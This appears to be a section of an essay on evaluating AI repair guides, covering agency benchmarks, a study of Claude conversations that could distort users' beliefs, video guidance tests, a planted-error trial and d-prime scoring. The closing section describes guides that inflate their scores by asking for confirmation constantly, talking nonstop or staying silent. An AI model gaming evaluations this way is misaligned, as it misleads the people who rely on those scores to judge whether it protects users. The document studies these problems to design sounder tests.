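The 25 models tested averaged 33.5% on encouraging learning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 62%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. Four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values.

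To check o3's marking, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for one person's agreement with the others. This suggests that o3 approximates average opinion about what supports a person's agency fairly well, but the researchers didn't observe how the replies affected anyone.

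Each test consists of one typed message and one reply, which is very different from guiding someone through a repair. "Stop. Hands out. Measure it" would lose many points under the learning scheme, though it is the right instruction for a trainee who is reaching for a charged capacitor. The scores may also not apply to a guide with its own instructions. One Claude model that had stood out for its clarifying questions scored lower after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit. Other models were less sensitive, but a spoken guide nearly always has to be brief, so its developer would need to rerun the tests with the guide's actual settings.

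### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Claude during one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

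Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or made judgments against their own values. A thumbs-down therefore reflects harm that the user has noticed. Someone who replaces a 45-microfarad capacitor with a 35 and feels cold air would probably rate the guide highly because they haven't noticed the mistake.

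Her repair would hardly show up in this study, because the filter removed purely technical conversations and the grading scheme treats help with technical tasks as no threat to a person's control over their actions. The researchers argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Even if they had counted lost skill, they could not have seen a technician's judgment fade over a hundred repairs, because they graded each conversation separately. A grader also can't tell from the instruction "Fit the 35" that the label shows 45.

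### Tests that include the camera

Newer benchmarks show an AI a video of someone working and score what it says and when. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,458 videos of cooking, exercise and other practical tasks. A model earns points for staying silent when nobody needs help, and when somebody does, another AI grades what the model says. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 33 out of 100 when the right response was a routine instruction, but only 20 when it was to point out an error. A version of Qwen3.5 got the highest overall score, 45.7, "largely by speaking less".

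*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems in November, including Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google introduced in September. It used recordings in which a human instructor watched through a learner's camera and talked the learner through a task. The researchers marked whether the learner needed each of the instructor's remarks and the period in which it would have been useful. An AI judge then decided whether a system had made an equivalent remark, and better-timed remarks scored higher.

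The human instructors scored above 0.88 out of 1 on making necessary remarks that the learner hadn't asked for, while every AI system scored below 0.07. This exaggerates the gap, because the researchers derived the right answers from what those same instructors had said, but the systems were still plainly poor at the task. When the researchers told Gemini exactly when to speak, its score on one set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26, so bad timing was only part of its problem. A guide needs to be able to make such remarks if it goes quiet so that a trainee can learn and promises to speak up if something goes wrong.

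The recordings also show that the right amount of help varies. A remark was necessary at only 13% of completed steps when learners had seen the recipe in advance, compared with 66% when they depended on the instructor.

A high score on such a benchmark doesn't even prove that the AI used the video. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tried a timer that announces a mistake 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30. On a benchmark called Ego-MC-Bench, it scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while the best published result was 0.27. This score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of mistakes caught. The timer benefited from a rule that accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the marked moment. It was useless at confirming that a step was finished, but the mistake score alone would rank it above every model. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026)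 reports that a common test of mistake detection cuts each recording at the first mistake, so a rule based only on time can be right in every case.

Chen addresses this by comparing two moments that come equally long after a step begins, one when the step is finished and one when it isn't. A timer can do no better than chance on such pairs. A small model that Chen trained on similar pairs was right 90 to 92% of the time.

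Before anyone wears a guide, these benchmarks can show whether it misses mistakes. But the learners in the recordings were responding to a human instructor and never heard the AI, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have followed the AI when it was wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

To test whether a guide protects judgment, researchers have to give people wrong instructions on purpose and later take the guide away. For the capacitor repair, they could randomly assign beginners to a guide that gives only instructions, one that adds reasons people can check, or one that reduces its help as the person improves. All three would use the same model, so they would differ only in how they guided people. A fourth group would use a printed manual, so that researchers could see whether any of the guides was better than none.

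| Stage | What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First day, with the assigned guide | Five short repairs of about 20 steps each, with four planted errors after the first repair | Assisted performance, and refusals while the guide is running |
| First day, alone | One repair | Skill straight after practice |
| Six weeks later, alone | The same repair, then one on a different model of air conditioner | Skill that has lasted, and whether it carries over |
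| Six weeks later, with a guide that is the same for everyone | More repairs, with new planted errors | Judgment that people have kept |

During practice, an instruction such as "Fit the 35, which should match the old part" may help people catch the error simply by telling them where to look. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that they would look without the prompt. In the last stage, everyone hears the same bare instruction, "Fit the 35", so any difference between the groups must come from what they took away from practice. The shared guide also solves a problem with the third group, whose own guide gives so few instructions by the fifth repair that there is little left to get wrong. The unassisted repairs come first on that day because any guide would remind people of the procedure.

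A planted error is a fair test only if people could have recognised it, so researchers should first show each one to other beginners, warn them that something may be wrong, and drop any error that most of them can't find. They should also include correct instructions that look odd, such as "Fit the 35" for a unit that needs a 35 but has a 45 fitted. A person who refuses that instruction without reading the unit's label has also made a mistake.

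Four errors in 100 instructions is probably more than a good guide would make, and people who catch one will watch for others. Their response to the first planted error is therefore the best evidence of how they would normally behave, and researchers should report it separately.

Such a trial needs many more people than most studies of guidance have had. The driving studies in Proximal State Nudging, for example, had ten people in each group. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% refusal rate from a 70% one, researchers need about 350 planted errors in each group. If each person sees four errors and every response is independent, that takes about 90 people per group. But someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next, and a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the number to about 170 per group, or 510 for three guides.

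### Keeping people safe, and telling them afterwards

Nobody should risk a shock in this test, so the practice units can run on a harmless voltage, with capacitors that don't hold a charge and a lamp that lights up when someone touches a part that would be live in a real unit. Researchers should never plant an error in a step that protects people, such as cutting the power, testing with the meter or discharging the capacitor, because someone might remember the error and repeat it at home. A supervisor should watch every repair and be able to stop it.

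Researchers should tell people before they agree to take part that the guide can be wrong and that some details will be explained only at the end. A full explanation on the first day would spoil the test six weeks later. But a supervisor should correct any wrong repair before the person leaves, without saying that the guide's error was deliberate. The correction will make some people warier of the guide and so weaken the later test a little, but that is better than letting them go home with a false belief about electrical equipment.

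At the end, the researchers should show people each planted error, explain why it was there, and let them withdraw their data. Anyone who drops out should get the same explanation at once. If the participants are employees, their employer should never see individual results. A trainee who thinks her boss is counting her refusals will behave as she does at work, where questioning a part can cost her $20.

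### How to score refusals

A test should measure how often people refuse right instructions as well as wrong ones, because a guide can raise the share of wrong instructions refused by making people suspicious of everything. Suppose people using guide A refuse 60% of wrong instructions and 5% of right ones, while people using guide B refuse 70% of wrong instructions and 30% of right ones. Guide B's users stop more errors, but they are also six times as likely to reject a right instruction.

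The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people tell wrong steps from right ones, separately from how willing they are to refuse. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. It is based on a model in which every step causes some unease, wrong steps cause more on average, and people refuse when their unease passes a threshold. If unease follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong steps, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations.

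To calculate it, researchers convert each refusal rate to a normal score, *z*. This is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. Then

d′ = *z*(share of wrong steps refused) − *z*(share of right steps refused).

| | Wrong steps refused | Right steps refused | *z* for wrong steps | *z* for right steps | d′ |
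|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide A | 60% | 5% | 0.253 | −1.645 | 1.90 |
| Guide B | 70% | 30% | 0.524 | −0.524 | 1.05 |

B's users refuse more steps than A's but are worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. If A's users grew wary enough to refuse 30% of right steps, as B's users do, and their d′ stayed at 1.90, they would refuse about 92% of wrong steps, compared with 70% for B's users. A person who refused at random would have a d′ of 0, however often they refused.

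The index doesn't account for how common errors are or how serious they are. In 10,000 instructions of which 100 are wrong, A's users would stop 60 errors and refuse 495 correct steps. B's users would stop 70 errors and refuse 2,970 correct steps, which is almost 250 more needless refusals for each extra error caught. If sorting out a needless refusal takes five minutes, catching each extra error would take more than 20 hours, which would be worthwhile only if the errors were very serious. Researchers should therefore report both refusal rates alongside d′.

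If each person sees only four planted errors, many people will catch all of them or none. Their individual d′ scores are then unusable, because d′ is calculated from the z-score of the hit rate, which is infinite at 100% or 0%. Researchers can instead pool the responses within each group, or use a statistical model that estimates the group's d′ while allowing for differences between people.

The researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A trainee might say no, ask a question, or fit the right part without a word. All three should count, since each stops the error, but the researchers should record them separately. After the last session, they can play back the errors a trainee followed and ask what the trainee was thinking. A trainee who never saw the mismatch may need the guide to give a reason that points to it, while one who saw it and assumed that the guide knew better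 may need a guide that takes hesitation seriously.

### Simulated users first, then people

Developers can test much of a guide's behaviour without spending months on trials with people. They can have a simulated user refuse the same step in a hundred different ways and check whether the guide changes its plan, offers a safe place to stop, or just repeats the order more firmly. They can also use simulated users to check whether the guide keeps its danger warnings after someone says "Just tell me what to do", and whether it reduces its help after several successful repairs. Recorded video can show whether the guide reads dirty labels correctly. These tests take hours, and a guide that fails them isn't ready for people to use.

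A simulated user can't show how often a real beginner, with sore knees and a torch in her mouth, would notice the 35. Tests with real people are also needed to find out whether they stop listening to reasons, defer to a confident voice or remember the procedure after six weeks. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark because tests with users are so expensive, but they agree that guides must eventually be tested with real users.

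### High scores that protect nobody

Once a company uses a test to choose its guide, the guide's score may rise without any benefit to users. The simplest way to raise it is to ask for confirmation at every step, which may earn a better score from an AI judge that reads only the transcript. Planted errors expose this tactic, because people who say yes to everything refuse wrong steps no more often than right ones, so their d′ is zero.

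A guide can also raise its score by talking constantly. Zhao and colleagues built a version of their system with a simpler rule for deciding when to speak. It made almost 15 unprompted remarks a minute, compared with 1.3 for the original, and on one set of recordings its score for timely help rose from 0.05 to 0.12. More than 60% of its unprompted remarks were repeats. They caught the problem because they also measured the share of remarks that were useful, which fell from 7% to 2%. Other tests favor silence. Chen found that on GuideMe's measures of when to speak, a guide that never spoke would have matched or beaten 11 of the 13 results in the main table.

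A company could also choose planted errors that are too easy to spot, such as an instruction to fit a capacitor that is obviously too large. An outside group should therefore choose the errors and keep them secret until the trial. It should also choose the unfamiliar air conditioner for the later test, because technicians drilled on one model could score very well on it without knowing how to work on any other.
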